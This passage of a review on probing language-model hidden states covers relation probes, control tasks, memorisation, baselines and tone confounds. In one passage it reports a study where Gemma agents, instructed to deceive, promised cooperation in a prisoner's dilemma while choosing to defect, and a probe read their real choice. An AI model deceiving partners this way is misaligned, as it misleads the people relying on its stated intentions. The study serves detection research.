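These results come from only 16 relations, and the measures tend to be correlated. A star's constellation, for example, has only 88 possible values, is usually the only link between the two entities, and appears in sentences that resemble one another. Popovič and Färber say that they cannot separate these explanations. "Follows" is an exception, because it has the most possible second entities but scored well above the family relations.

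Given the link with similar wording, the probes may simply have recognised typical vocabulary. For example, a sentence that mentions a bridge probably expresses "crosses", whatever else it contains. Popovič and Färber tested this by dividing the probe's evidence for its chosen relation among the tokens of the prompt, which is possible because each head's contribution is a sum over tokens and the probe is linear. They then compared each token's share of the evidence with how typical the token was of that relation in the training examples.

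The rank correlation between how much evidence a token supplied and how typical it was came to only about 0.1, where 1 means the two orderings agree fully and 0 means they are unrelated. Still, typical tokens supplied 48% to 49% of the evidence for the chosen relation. Only 5% to 8% of the probe's errors closely followed the typical vocabulary. Popovič and Färber conclude that vocabulary may contribute but is not the main factor.

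This is somewhat reassuring, but the last figure covers only errors. Typical vocabulary usually points to the right relation, so a probe that relied on it would mostly be correct, and those correct answers would not appear in the count. Tracing evidence to a token also does not show that the word itself supplied it, because the hidden state at "bridge" can contain information from earlier words.

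A related task suggests that some relations may also be easier partly because their answers are prominent. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's answer to a factual question by applying a linear map to the hidden state of the first entity. The prediction matched the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital, but only 7.5% of the time for a person's father. They could anticipate much of this variation without looking at the relation, by putting each entity in the phrase "... is known for" and measuring how strongly its hidden state pointed to the answer. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear map. Countries are more strongly associated with their capitals than most people are with their fathers, which may partly explain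 the gap between those two relations.

Even here, some high scores were easy to get. When the researchers asked about the universities of 91 people, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of them.

### At what depth relations become readable

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) compared the layers where probes best read the meanings of single words with the layers where they best read relations between two items. The first set of experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. For single words, the probes received phrases such as "An apple" and predicted properties that people had listed for each object, such as whether it is edible. Accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7.

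Three experiments then tested pairs:

- In one, 342 texts combined an object with a scene, such as a tractor and a farm. A regression predicted how likely people had judged it that the object would be found there. The best layer was 11.
- Another used 60 word pairs, including "church" and "organ", that people had rated for relatedness. The best layer was similar.
- The last paired an animal with a food and asked whether the animal would eat it. The best layer was 10.

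In the animal test, Bogdan trained the classifier on plant-eaters and tested it on meat-eaters, or the reverse. A leaf is food for a deer but not for a meat-eater, so a classifier that had only learned "leaf means yes" would get the test items wrong. It had to detect whether the animal and the food fit together. This is the two-bloc problem again, with plants and plant-eaters on one side and meat and meat-eaters on the other.

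Overall, relations between two items were most readable in layers 8 to 12, after the peak for single words and slightly before the peak for analogies between four items (layers 10 to 15). A model presumably has to process the meaning of each word before it can relate the words. These tests covered only whether two items go together, so they do not show where a model distinguishes one kind of relation from another. Diera and Scherp did test this distinction. Accuracy in their study was spread broadly around the middle layers, and the best layer was too uncertain to identify.

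The pattern was more complicated in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The relation between two items was most readable in layers 12 to 16, became less so, and then peaked again in layers 25 to 33. The second peak is about as far through the model, proportionally, as the single peak in the smaller one. Bogdan offers possible explanations but considers them speculative. Because of the dip between the peaks, testing a probe at only one layer, such as layer 20, could underestimate what the model represents. The larger model did clearly better than the smaller one on the animal test but about the same on general relatedness.

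Results also depend on where in the text the hidden state is read. When Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated filler after the pair and read the hidden state at the last filler word, classifiers could still tell whether the two items were related with above-chance accuracy, but the best layers were deeper than without the filler.

### How the choice of classes changes the score

On Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy that Popovič and Färber measured fell from 91% with five relations to 85% with ten and 72% with sixteen. Some decline is inevitable because guessing becomes less successful. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much of the distance between guessing and perfection a probe covers:

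(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The results are 0.89, 0.83 and 0.70, so the task itself also became harder. The sentences with reversed entities may explain part of the last drop. Another reason is that the options include similar relations more often. If a test draws five of the 16 relations at random and "mother" is one of them, there is a 52% chance that neither "child" nor "spouse" is among the other four. With all 16, both are always among the options.

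Diera and Scherp's results show the same effect on a smaller scale. Accuracy on more general terms was 88% in an additional test that used only more general terms, more specific terms and random pairs, compared with 75% when synonyms and antonyms were also included.

Comparing their study with that of Cao and colleagues shows how much the design can matter. Both used Llama 3.1 8B and WordNet, and both kept test words out of the training data. But antonyms were the easiest class in one study and among the hardest in the other:

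| | Words in one sentence (Diera and Scherp) | Words in separate sentences (Cao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 5, equally common | 7, very unequal |
| Share of antonyms in the data | 20% | 3.5% |
| Distinct antonym pairs | 1,000 | 137 pairs of word senses |
| Hidden state | average over the sentence, best layer | the word itself, last layer |
| Result for antonyms | 98% accuracy | F1 of 0.15 |
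| Result for unrelated pairs | 93% accuracy | F1 of 0.62 |

The difference between accuracy and F1 cannot by itself explain such a large gap. Any of the other differences between the studies might explain it, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. Neither study is therefore good evidence that Llama represents antonyms well or badly in general.

Unequal class sizes can also change which relation appears easiest. In Cao and colleagues' raw scores, Llama did much better on more general terms than on wholes (0.49 against 0.32), but more general terms were about four times as common in the data. Subtracting the score a probe could achieve with random vectors put wholes slightly ahead (0.27 against 0.25).

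Probes identified unrelated pairs well in both studies, which is not surprising because the researchers chose random words. Words such as "dog" and "table" usually have little to do with each other, so a probe can often recognise the pair as unrelated by their different topics. Pairs such as "dog" and "leash" would be a harder test, because they are closely associated but are neither synonyms, antonyms nor kinds of each other. Popovič and Färber did not include unrelated pairs. Every sentence they used expressed one of the listed relations, so their figures do not show whether a probe can tell when none of them applies.

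The choice of neutral pairs matters especially for signed relations. Suppose the neutral pairs in the running example were countries with no connection at all. A probe might recognise all of them and still be unable to distinguish sanctions from aid. If it guessed between negative and positive for the other pairs, it would get half of them right, and its balanced accuracy would be 67%, twice the chance level of 33%. Scoring it only on negative against positive pairs, where guessing gives 50%, would reveal the problem.

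Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, avoid this by scoring the existence and the type of a relation separately. They wrote short descriptions of family trees, metro maps, spatial layouts, ordered variables and groups of people, with sentences such as "The pilot follows the teacher." Each prompt ended by listing the entities in a fixed order, and the probe read their hidden states there. For entities with hidden states x and y, it computes

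δ = B(x − y)

where B is a matrix learned in training. The length of δ should reflect how many relations one has to follow to get from one entity to the other, and its direction should reflect the type of relation between them.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation with the correct answers was about 0.80 for whether a relation exists and between 0.50 and 0.70 for its type, with the best results around layers 12 to 15 of 32. An otherwise identical model with random weights scored close to zero on both. The gap between 0.80 and the lower figures is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy, because most entries in the table of correct types are zero, and so many ties keep a rank correlation below 1 even for a very good probe.

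Among the domains, relation type was hardest to read for metro maps. For metro maps and the groups of people, adding two entities to the description cut the type score by more than half. Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested the probe on entity names and wordings absent from its training. New wordings lowered the scores modestly and new names lowered them much more, but the scores stayed well above chance.

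## How can a probe score well when the model has not learned the relation?

A probe can score well if one label is common, one of the two entities predicts the label by itself, the probe has memorised names, or certain words in the sentence reveal the label. In all these cases, the hidden states may contain nothing about how the two entities relate. Researchers can test for each case, but no single test covers them all.

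### Unequal classes

In a test set with 60 neutral pairs, 25 positive and 15 negative, always answering "neutral" gives 60% accuracy but only 33% balanced accuracy.

Partial success is harder to spot. If a probe correctly labels 58 of 60 neutral pairs, 20 of 25 positive pairs and 3 of 15 negative pairs, its accuracy is 81% and its balanced accuracy is 66%. Readers can't tell from either figure that the probe misses four out of five negative pairs, so a study should also give the accuracy for each class. Balanced accuracy is also noisy when a class is small. Here each negative pair counts for 2.2 percentage points, four times as much as a neutral pair.

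A probe can score higher than one divided by the number of classes without any real information. One way to measure this baseline is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this ten times for each of three training runs of its models. One task had six possible answers, so random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The shuffled-label probes averaged 17.5% to 17.9% because some answers were more common at certain positions in the input, and the shuffling preserved this. The real probes reached at least 93.8%, so the difference hardly mattered here, but it could matter for a probe that scores a few points above chance.

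### When one entity is enough

Balanced accuracy does not protect against shortcuts that involve only one entity. Suppose two of ten entities are hostile to everyone, including each other. Of the 45 unordered pairs, the 17 that include at least one of these two are negative, and the other 28 are split evenly and at random between neutral and positive. A probe that only identifies the two hostile entities gets all 17 negative pairs right. If it labels the rest "neutral", it gets another 14 right. Its accuracy is then 69% (31 of 45) and its balanced accuracy is 67%, although it uses no information about how any particular pair is related.

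A probe can use many shortcuts to predict word relations that the model has not learned. In most of the datasets that Levy and colleagues used, for example, a classifier could do nearly as well from the second word alone as from both words.

*Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) shows how much this can inflate a score. The researchers trained classifiers on pairs of word vectors to tell a word's more general terms from random words. The best classifier had an average precision of 0.995 over its 100 top-ranked pairs, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. The researchers then added to the test 139 wrong pairs made by recombining correct ones, such as "rifle" with "animal" and "salmon" with "weapon". The classifier accepted 121 of them, and its average precision fell to 0.575. A simpler measure, which compares the contexts in which the two words occur and needs no training,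 had scored only 0.818 on the original test but scored 0.882 on the new one.

A researcher can check for such shortcuts by training the same kind of probe on the first entity alone and then on the second alone, but these baselines can underestimate the problem. In the ten-entity example, a probe given one member of each pair can get only about 51% right, because it has no information about whether the other member is one of the two hostile entities. A linear probe that adds a separate score for each entity can reach the full 69%, so it is a useful third baseline.

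Another check is to test only on a set of pairs in which each entity has equally many negative, neutral and positive partners. This is easy to arrange with invented countries, since each of the 20 can have six partners of each kind, with one partner left out. It may be impossible with real data. The two hostile entities in the example have no neutral or positive partners, so the test would have to drop all 17 of their pairs, which are the only negative ones. Such a dataset cannot show whether a probe detects hostility between two particular entities.

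### Memorised names and control tasks

A probe with many weights can also learn a label for each name. In the running example, each country comes first in about 15 of the 304 training sentences, which may be enough for the probe to associate its name with a label.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how easily a probe can do this. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but assigns each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. In their part-of-speech experiment, there were 45 possible labels. Because the assignment is arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and recalling its label. It can do no better than chance on words that were not in its training data. They define selectivity as

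selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large network was much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly disabling parts of it during training, did not reliably help.

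For relations, the researcher has to decide what receives a random label. If each ordered pair gets its own label and appears in only one sentence, nothing in the training data predicts the labels of the test pairs, so every probe scores about 33% on the control task. Selectivity would then look high for any probe that did well on the real task, even though the control had tested nothing. Assigning one random label to each country avoids this problem, because the same countries appear in both training and test pairs.

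Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, describe a similar effect in a study of how two Pythia models acquire concepts during training. In five of their twelve tasks, a linear probe predicted statistics of tokens and short token sequences, such as how common they are. None of the test tokens or sequences had been used to train the probe, so memorising could not help. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The control probes' R² stayed below zero, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. With this split, the raw score is easier to interpret than selectivity.

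Their other seven tasks shared words between training and test data. Selectivity was negative throughout training for two of these, which were predicting how far a word is from the word it depends on grammatically and how deep the word sits in the sentence's structure. Both properties depend largely on context. Wang and colleagues explain that a word's identity is easier to read from the hidden states, so the control probe did better than the real one. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the models were learning something about both properties.

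Selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, which can differ from how much it did memorise. In the running example, the researcher assigns labels to pairs at random, so the names are almost no help in predicting the label of a new pair. Even if a probe scored 90% on a control task with one random label per country, its 95% on the real task could not have come from memorised names. A probe can also be highly selective when the model has not learned the relation. For example, a probe that only detected the word "sanctions" would be highly selective, because the control labels depend on the countries and not on the wording. Barez and colleagues therefore claim more than the test can show when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

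Hidden states also affect the control score. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on both the real and control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets labels from a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The researchers concluded that success on random labels may not be due to the probe alone.

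A control is more informative when it targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) read hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether patching (copying a state into another computation) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B.

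The same idea would work for relations. A researcher could shuffle the real labels among all pairs that begin with Velmora, do the same for every other country, and retrain the probe. A probe that relied only on Velmora being usually hostile would score as well as before. A lower score would show that the original probe had used something else, which could be the second country, the particular pair or the wording. Repeating the test with pairs that share a second country would help distinguish these possibilities.

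### Which pairs to hold out

If the researcher in the running example chooses the 76 test pairs at random, every country will almost certainly appear in the training data too. The reverse of any given test pair also has an 80% chance of being in the training set. For relations that are usually mutual, such as hostility, the probe may therefore have been trained on the answer. Both orders of a pair should go on the same side of the split.

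An entity-disjoint split is stricter. Suppose the researcher sets aside four of the 20 countries. The other 16 form 240 ordered pairs, some of which can also serve as test pairs. The different kinds of test pair rule out different shortcuts:

| Countries in the test pair | Pairs available | A high score rules out | It could still come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the training data, but not together | Some of the 240 | Memorised pairs | Memorised facts about either country |
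| One in the training data, one new | 128 | Dependence on knowing both names | Memorised facts about the familiar country |
| Both new | 12 | Memorised names | Types of country, or the wording |

Twelve test pairs are too few for a reliable result, since each counts for more than eight percentage points. The researcher could repeat the test with other countries set aside or invent more countries. With 100 countries, setting aside 20 would give 380 test pairs in which both countries are new.

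The data used to choose a probe's settings should also contain entities that are not in the training data. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) points out that the chosen settings will otherwise tend to favour memorisation. The same paper objects that a fully disjoint split is unlike most practical uses, where a classifier is given a new pair but has already seen one or both of the words. This is a good reason to report results on both disjoint and overlapping splits.

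Entity-disjoint splits do not remove every shortcut based on one entity. *Hypernyms under Siege* tested classifiers with separate vocabularies for the training and test sets, and the classifiers did not do dramatically worse. The paper suggests that they may have learned which regions of the vector space contain typical general terms. For example, "device" was in the training data and "appliance" in the test data, and the two have similar vectors. Similarly, a probe might learn where the vectors of widely sanctioned countries lie and label every pair that includes such a country as negative. Levy and colleagues had found a much larger drop with separate vocabularies, but this may be because their split left relatively little training data.

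Some splits separate only one side of the relation. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), no subject appears in both the training and validation data. A probe therefore can't score well by memorising each person's birthplace, for example, but it can still learn which birthplaces are common unless the objects are also separate.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes a way to measure memorisation using the real labels. The researchers randomly split their training sentences into two halves, trained a probe on one, and compared its accuracy on words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other. Any gap suggests memorisation, because chance determines which words the probe has seen. They tested this by probing a Czech-to-English translation system for parts of speech. With fixed word vectors, the gap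 ranged from about 4 points with the full training data to 24 points with 50 sentences. With vectors that reflect context, it never exceeded 5 points. The method is mostly limited to rare words, because common ones nearly always appear in both halves.

### Words that give the label away

In the simplest version of the running example, a keyword search for "sanctions", "time zone" and "aid" would get every pair right, which is better than a probe that scores 95%.

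To test whether vocabulary explains a probe's score, a study needs a text baseline, a classifier that sees the words of the input but not the model's hidden states. It should use the same training and test pairs as the probe. Such a baseline would measure how well a classifier can score from the words alone, so it would test vocabulary more directly than Popovič and Färber did when they traced their probes' evidence back to typical words.

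A single word can account for much of a probe's accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next word, a verb, would be singular or plural. One to four nouns of the opposite number separated the subject from the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets". Always choosing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time. A baseline that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%, probably because a plural noun in that position usually meant a singular subject, and vice versa. The probe reached about 93%, so roughly two thirds of its lead over the more common answer could come from that one word. The remaining 8 points are better evidence that the model keeps track of the subject.

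Random vectors test for something else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, a study of what the RoBERTa model learns at each stage of training, compared their probes with three simpler baselines:

- Random guesses show what a probe could achieve with no information.
- A linear classifier on one fixed random vector per word can recognise each word but has no information about its meaning. Anything it achieves beyond the class frequencies must come from memorising.
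- A linear classifier on GloVe vectors (an older type that gives each word one fixed vector) has information about a word's general meaning but not about its context.

For relations, a researcher would give each entity a random vector in place of its hidden state. This baseline is useful only if the training and test pairs share entities. If the test pairs contain only new entities, as in Cao and colleagues' study, the baseline can learn only the class frequencies.

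A third comparison uses an untrained model with random weights. Such a model still passes on much of its input, so a probe may be able to recover the words and learn the labels from them. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, only slightly below the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. The difference was larger when a bilinear probe had to find the word that each word depends on (79.9% against 84.5%). By contrast, Diego-Simón and colleagues' probe scored close to zero on a random-weight model, so its success with the trained model must depend on what that model learned.

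*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and other methods can produce findings for networks with random weights that are as plausible as those for trained networks. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For a relation probe, these should include keyword spotting and the recognition of individual entities.

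### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the view that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define the purpose of probing as estimating mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty before seeing the hidden state, which is about 1.58 bits for three equally common labels. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate this exactly, but a probe q provides an upper limit. Its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. This is never lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so

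I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Suppose there are three equally likely labels. If a probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, its cross-entropy is 0.51 bits, so the hidden states contain at least 1.07 bits about the label. If a more complex probe gives it 0.9, the minimum rises to 1.43 bits. The more accurate probe gives a closer estimate of how much information the hidden states contain, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex it is. They also ask why memorising should count against a probe, given that people learn much of a language, including its words, by memorising.

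They point out that, under their definition, if different sentences always produce different hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do. Processing "Velmora has imposed sanctions on Ostrand" cannot add any information about the relation. An untrained network that kept all sentences distinct would also preserve all of this information, so mutual information cannot show whether a model has learned a relation.

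To make the measure more useful, Pimentel and colleagues calculated a "gain", the extra information in a model's hidden states compared with a simpler representation, such as one fixed vector per word. They tested a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT yielded more information than fastText vectors in only five. For the grammatical relation between two words, it did so in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12%. Some estimates for parts of speech were negative, which should be impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data and conclude that researchers need a precise definition of how easy information is to extract.

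*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Without a probe, sending 380 labels from three equally common classes takes about 602 bits. A probe that has found a simple rule can reduce the total considerably, but one that has memorised the labels saves little, because describing what it has memorised takes many bits.

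The disagreement may be smaller in practice than it sounds. Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz, who found that control tasks and the information-based alternative are almost equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe. But the strongest available probe shows how much someone could find out about the label from the hidden states, while selectivity shows how far a particular probe could have got by memorising. A more useful test of whether a model has learned a relation is whether a modest probe can find the relation from limited data and recognise it between new entities.

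### Checks for a three-way probe

A study that probes for negative, neutral and positive relations should report the following:

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Class balance | Give the number of pairs and the accuracy for each class, plus balanced accuracy | The probe does well on only one or two classes |
| One-entity baselines | Train probes on each entity alone, and one that adds separate scores for both | Any of them comes close to the main probe |
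| Matched pairs | Test on pairs in which each entity has all three labels equally often | The score drops sharply |
| Control tasks | Give each entity a random label; separately, shuffle the real labels among pairs that share an entity; repeat both several times | The probe also does well on random labels, or barely beats the shuffled version |
| Held-out entities | Report separate scores for new pairs of familiar entities and for pairs of new entities | The score for new entities is near chance |
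| Text baseline | Train a classifier on the words of the input, with the same split | It matches the probe |
| Random vectors and untrained model | Train the same probe on each | Either comes close to the trained model |

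## Does a probe for negative, neutral and positive relations read the relation or the tone of the text?

In the running example, every hostile sentence is bad news and every friendly one is good news, so a probe that detected only tone would label all of them correctly. No published study seems to rule this out, or even to train a probe on a current model to sort pairs of entities into negative, neutral and positive. The closest evidence comes from studies of related questions, and much of it makes tone a serious alternative explanation.

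### The nearest studies

Diego-Simón and colleagues came closest. Their descriptions of groups of people used two relations, "helps" and "follows", each in active and passive form ("is helped by"). Neither is hostile. Their tables of correct answers contain −1, 0 and +1, but −1 means that the relation runs from the second entity to the first. The results suggest that a model can keep track of who helps whom, but not that it distinguishes help from harm.

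Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, probed for something closer to hostility. Copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers instructed some agents to be deceptive. They took 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent's message promised cooperation, and trained a probe to predict whether the agent had chosen to cooperate. The probe's AUC was 1.00, against 0.76 for a classifier given facts from the prompt and 0.65 for one given the text of the message.

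The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 25 of the rounds were in the rarer class, and the hidden state came from the point where the model declares its action, so the probe may have detected little more than the word the model was about to write. A single move is also not a relation, since an agent can defect once against a partner it has cooperated with for 20 rounds.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) measures tone and does not try to measure relations. The researchers ran each agent's message through Llama 3.1 8B and compared the hidden state at the last token with directions for emotions. The scores describe the message as a whole. If an agent complains angrily to a friend about a third agent, the message gets a high score for anger even though the agent is on good terms with the friend.

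### Where the labels come from

Researchers have built several datasets of signed relations between real entities, mostly to train systems that analyse news and politics. In *Who Blames or Endorses Whom?*, Park, Pan and Joo (2021) paid annotators to label 16,228 sentences from English-language news, each naming at least two political entities. For a given pair, the annotators chose from five labels: neutral, positive in either direction, or negative in either direction. They had to judge from the sentence alone and ignore what they knew about the entities, so the labels describe stated relations.

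This is probably the most suitable of the existing datasets for a three-way probe, but it has several weaknesses:

- Park and colleagues found many of the sentences by searching for words of blame or support, which strengthens the link between the label and the vocabulary.
- Of the 5,624 sentences with a positive or negative label, 86% express an attitude of the first-named entity toward the second. A probe could therefore get the direction right most of the time from word order.
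- Annotators often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.26, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Park and colleagues consider this acceptable for a subjective task, but it limits how much a very high score on these labels could mean.
- Each pair gets only one label, so the data cannot show that two entities are hostile to each other, or that one likes the other and is disliked in return.

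The names alone also carry a good deal of information about the relation. A classifier given only word vectors for the two names had an average F1 of 0.41 across the five classes, compared with about 0.16 for always answering "neutral" and 0.68 for the best system, which used the sentence.

*Studying Attention Models in Sentiment Attitude Extraction Task* (Rusnachenko and Loukachevitch, 2020) uses RuSentRel, a collection of 73 Russian articles on international politics. Annotators had marked about 2,000 attitudes between entities, each positive or negative. To get a third class, the researchers automatically labelled as neutral every other pair of entities that shared a sentence. For example, one sentence mentions NATO, Russia and the Baltic Sea, and presents NATO and Russia as hostile to each other. If the annotators marked no attitude between NATO and the Baltic Sea, that pair became neutral.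 The researchers replaced the entities' names with placeholders so that a classifier could not rely on them.

*Classifying Dyads for Militarized Conflict Analysis* (Stoehr, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) takes its labels from the boxes in Wikipedia articles that list the sides in a war. Its dataset, ConflictWiki, covers 1,145 conflicts and contains 26,536 pairs of allies or enemies. It has no neutral class and leaves out pairs that never took part in the same conflict. When two entities had fought both together and against each other, the researchers labelled them allies if they had been on the same side more often, and enemies if not, including when there was a tie.

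Stoehr and colleagues also removed names and other explicit cues from the articles, keeping only counts of common nouns and adjectives. A classifier given these counts for the two entities' own articles could still tell allies from enemies with an F1 of 0.836, compared with 0.649 for always answering "allies". The classifier may have learned which kinds of entity tend to fight each other, such as governments and militant groups. The same entities appeared in both the training and test pairs, so it may also have learned facts about particular entities. A probe trained on ConflictWiki would need to beat this baseline before its score could be evidence about the language model.

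Even a correct label can cover very different relations. In a list of famous pairs, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) applies the label "enemy" to Sherlock Holmes and James Moriarty, Real Madrid and FC Barcelona, and the USA and the Soviet Union. Instead of using fixed labels, *No Permanent Friends or Enemies* (2019) learns a set of relation types from the verbs in news sentences that name two nations, and estimates a separate mix of types for each article. The method can therefore represent the same two nations as in conflict in one article and cooperating in another.

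### What "neutral" can mean

The neutral class is the hardest to define. It has at least four possible meanings, each with its own shortcut:

| Meaning | Example | What a probe might detect instead |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | Velmora and Ostrand have never had any contact. | Two unrelated topics |
| Not stated | A text names both countries but does not connect them. | Names that are far apart |
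| Indifferent | Velmora trades with Ostrand on the same terms as with everyone else. | Dry, official vocabulary |
| Mixed | Velmora sanctions Ostrand's banks and pays for its hospitals. | Strong words of both kinds |

RuSentRel's automatic labels could cover any of the first three, and possibly some mixed cases that the annotators left out. In the data from Park and colleagues, "neutral" means the sentence expresses no clear attitude, even if the two entities are at war. ConflictWiki labels mixed cases as either allies or enemies.

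Mixed and indifferent relations are especially easy to confuse because both fall near the middle of a single scale from hostile to friendly. Yet a country that faces sanctions and receives aid is in a very different position from one that its neighbour ignores. It is better to ask separately whether the text expresses anything friendly between the two entities and whether it expresses anything hostile. A mixed relation then gets two yeses and an indifferent one gets two noes. Pairs that the text does not connect need a separate label.

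### Why tone could explain a high score

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2024) found that a range of small models represent sentiment mostly along one direction, with positive at one end and negative at the other. A direction derived from only 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also gave sensible results on medical terms and on a French translation of *Harry Potter*.

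The models also stored sentiment on tokens with none of their own, such as commas, full stops and names. In one experiment, the model read a short story about people who love or hate parties and had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each description, the information stored at the full stops had 15% more influence on the answer than the descriptions themselves. This matters for the running example because its probe takes the hidden state at the full stop.

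Suppose v is the sentiment direction and t = v·h measures the tone of a sentence with hidden state h. If t is about −1 for the sanctions sentences, 0 for the time-zone sentences and 1 for the aid sentences, a linear probe can label every sentence correctly by using t in place of s in the formulas from the two-bloc example. The formulas become −t for "negative", 0.5 for "neutral" and t for "positive". Unlike s, which was a property of a pair of countries, t is a property of the sentence.

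This explanation is more general than the keyword problem, which a text baseline would reveal, because tone can depend on context as well as on single words. Tigges and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 27 phrases with negation, including "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it." In the first layer, "fail" and "doubt" were on the negative side of the sentiment direction. By the tenth layer, the sign had reversed for 96% of the phrases. A probe could therefore handle negation correctly and still detect only tone.

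### How recent studies control for wording

Two 2026 studies of valence, or how good or bad something is, try to rule out simpler explanations. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) kept the topic fixed and changed the outcome. One prompt was "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", another replaced "accepted into" with "rejected from", and a neutral version mentioned only an email about the program. Venkatesh measured how strongly three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters favoured words such as "congratulations" over words such as "sorry" and "noted". A set of prompts passed if the good news scored above the neutral version and the bad news scored below it.

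Between 69% and 85% of the 100 sets passed, depending on the model. A set passes only if two differences both have the right sign, which would happen 25% of the time if the signs were random, so the 50% chance level Venkatesh uses is too high. A model that responded only to the topic would move in the same direction both times and would almost never pass. The results are therefore strong evidence against an effect of topic alone.

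The flip test does much less to rule out an effect of single words. "Accepted" and "rejected" reveal the outcome, and Venkatesh acknowledges that words like "rejected" may be easy to detect without much context. Some prompts are harder for a keyword search, such as one in which biopsy results that "came back positive" are bad news. Results for such prompts alone would be more informative. The flip test also scores the model's output, not its hidden states.

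In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma 2 9B choose a number from 1 to 3 to earn points, and told it that one choice would also cause a feeling of pain or pleasure. A linear probe distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts with an AUC of 1.00 in the first two layers. A classifier that used only counts of words and two-word phrases reached an AUC of 0.741.

The gap of 0.26 is weak evidence that the model represents more than words, because the prompts follow a template in which "pleasure" replaces "pain", and anyone could sort them perfectly by searching for either word. The word-count classifier should also have reached 1.00 if it worked properly. Its original AUC was 0.259, so it tended to rank the prompts the wrong way round, and the researchers reversed the ranking to get 0.741. It is not clear why the classifier did so badly.

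The probes also had the advantage of being trained and scored on the same prompts. The templates allow only 36 different prompts (18 levels of intensity each for pain and pleasure), and a linear classifier with thousands of weights can separate 36 points under almost any labelling. Bianco and Shiller caution that the perfect score does not show that the representation is independent of wording.

Neither control would be enough for signed relations. Keeping the topic fixed does not help if one sentence contains "sanctions" and the other "aid", and a word-count baseline is useful only if it can detect the words that reveal the relation.

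### Whether emotions stay attached to an entity

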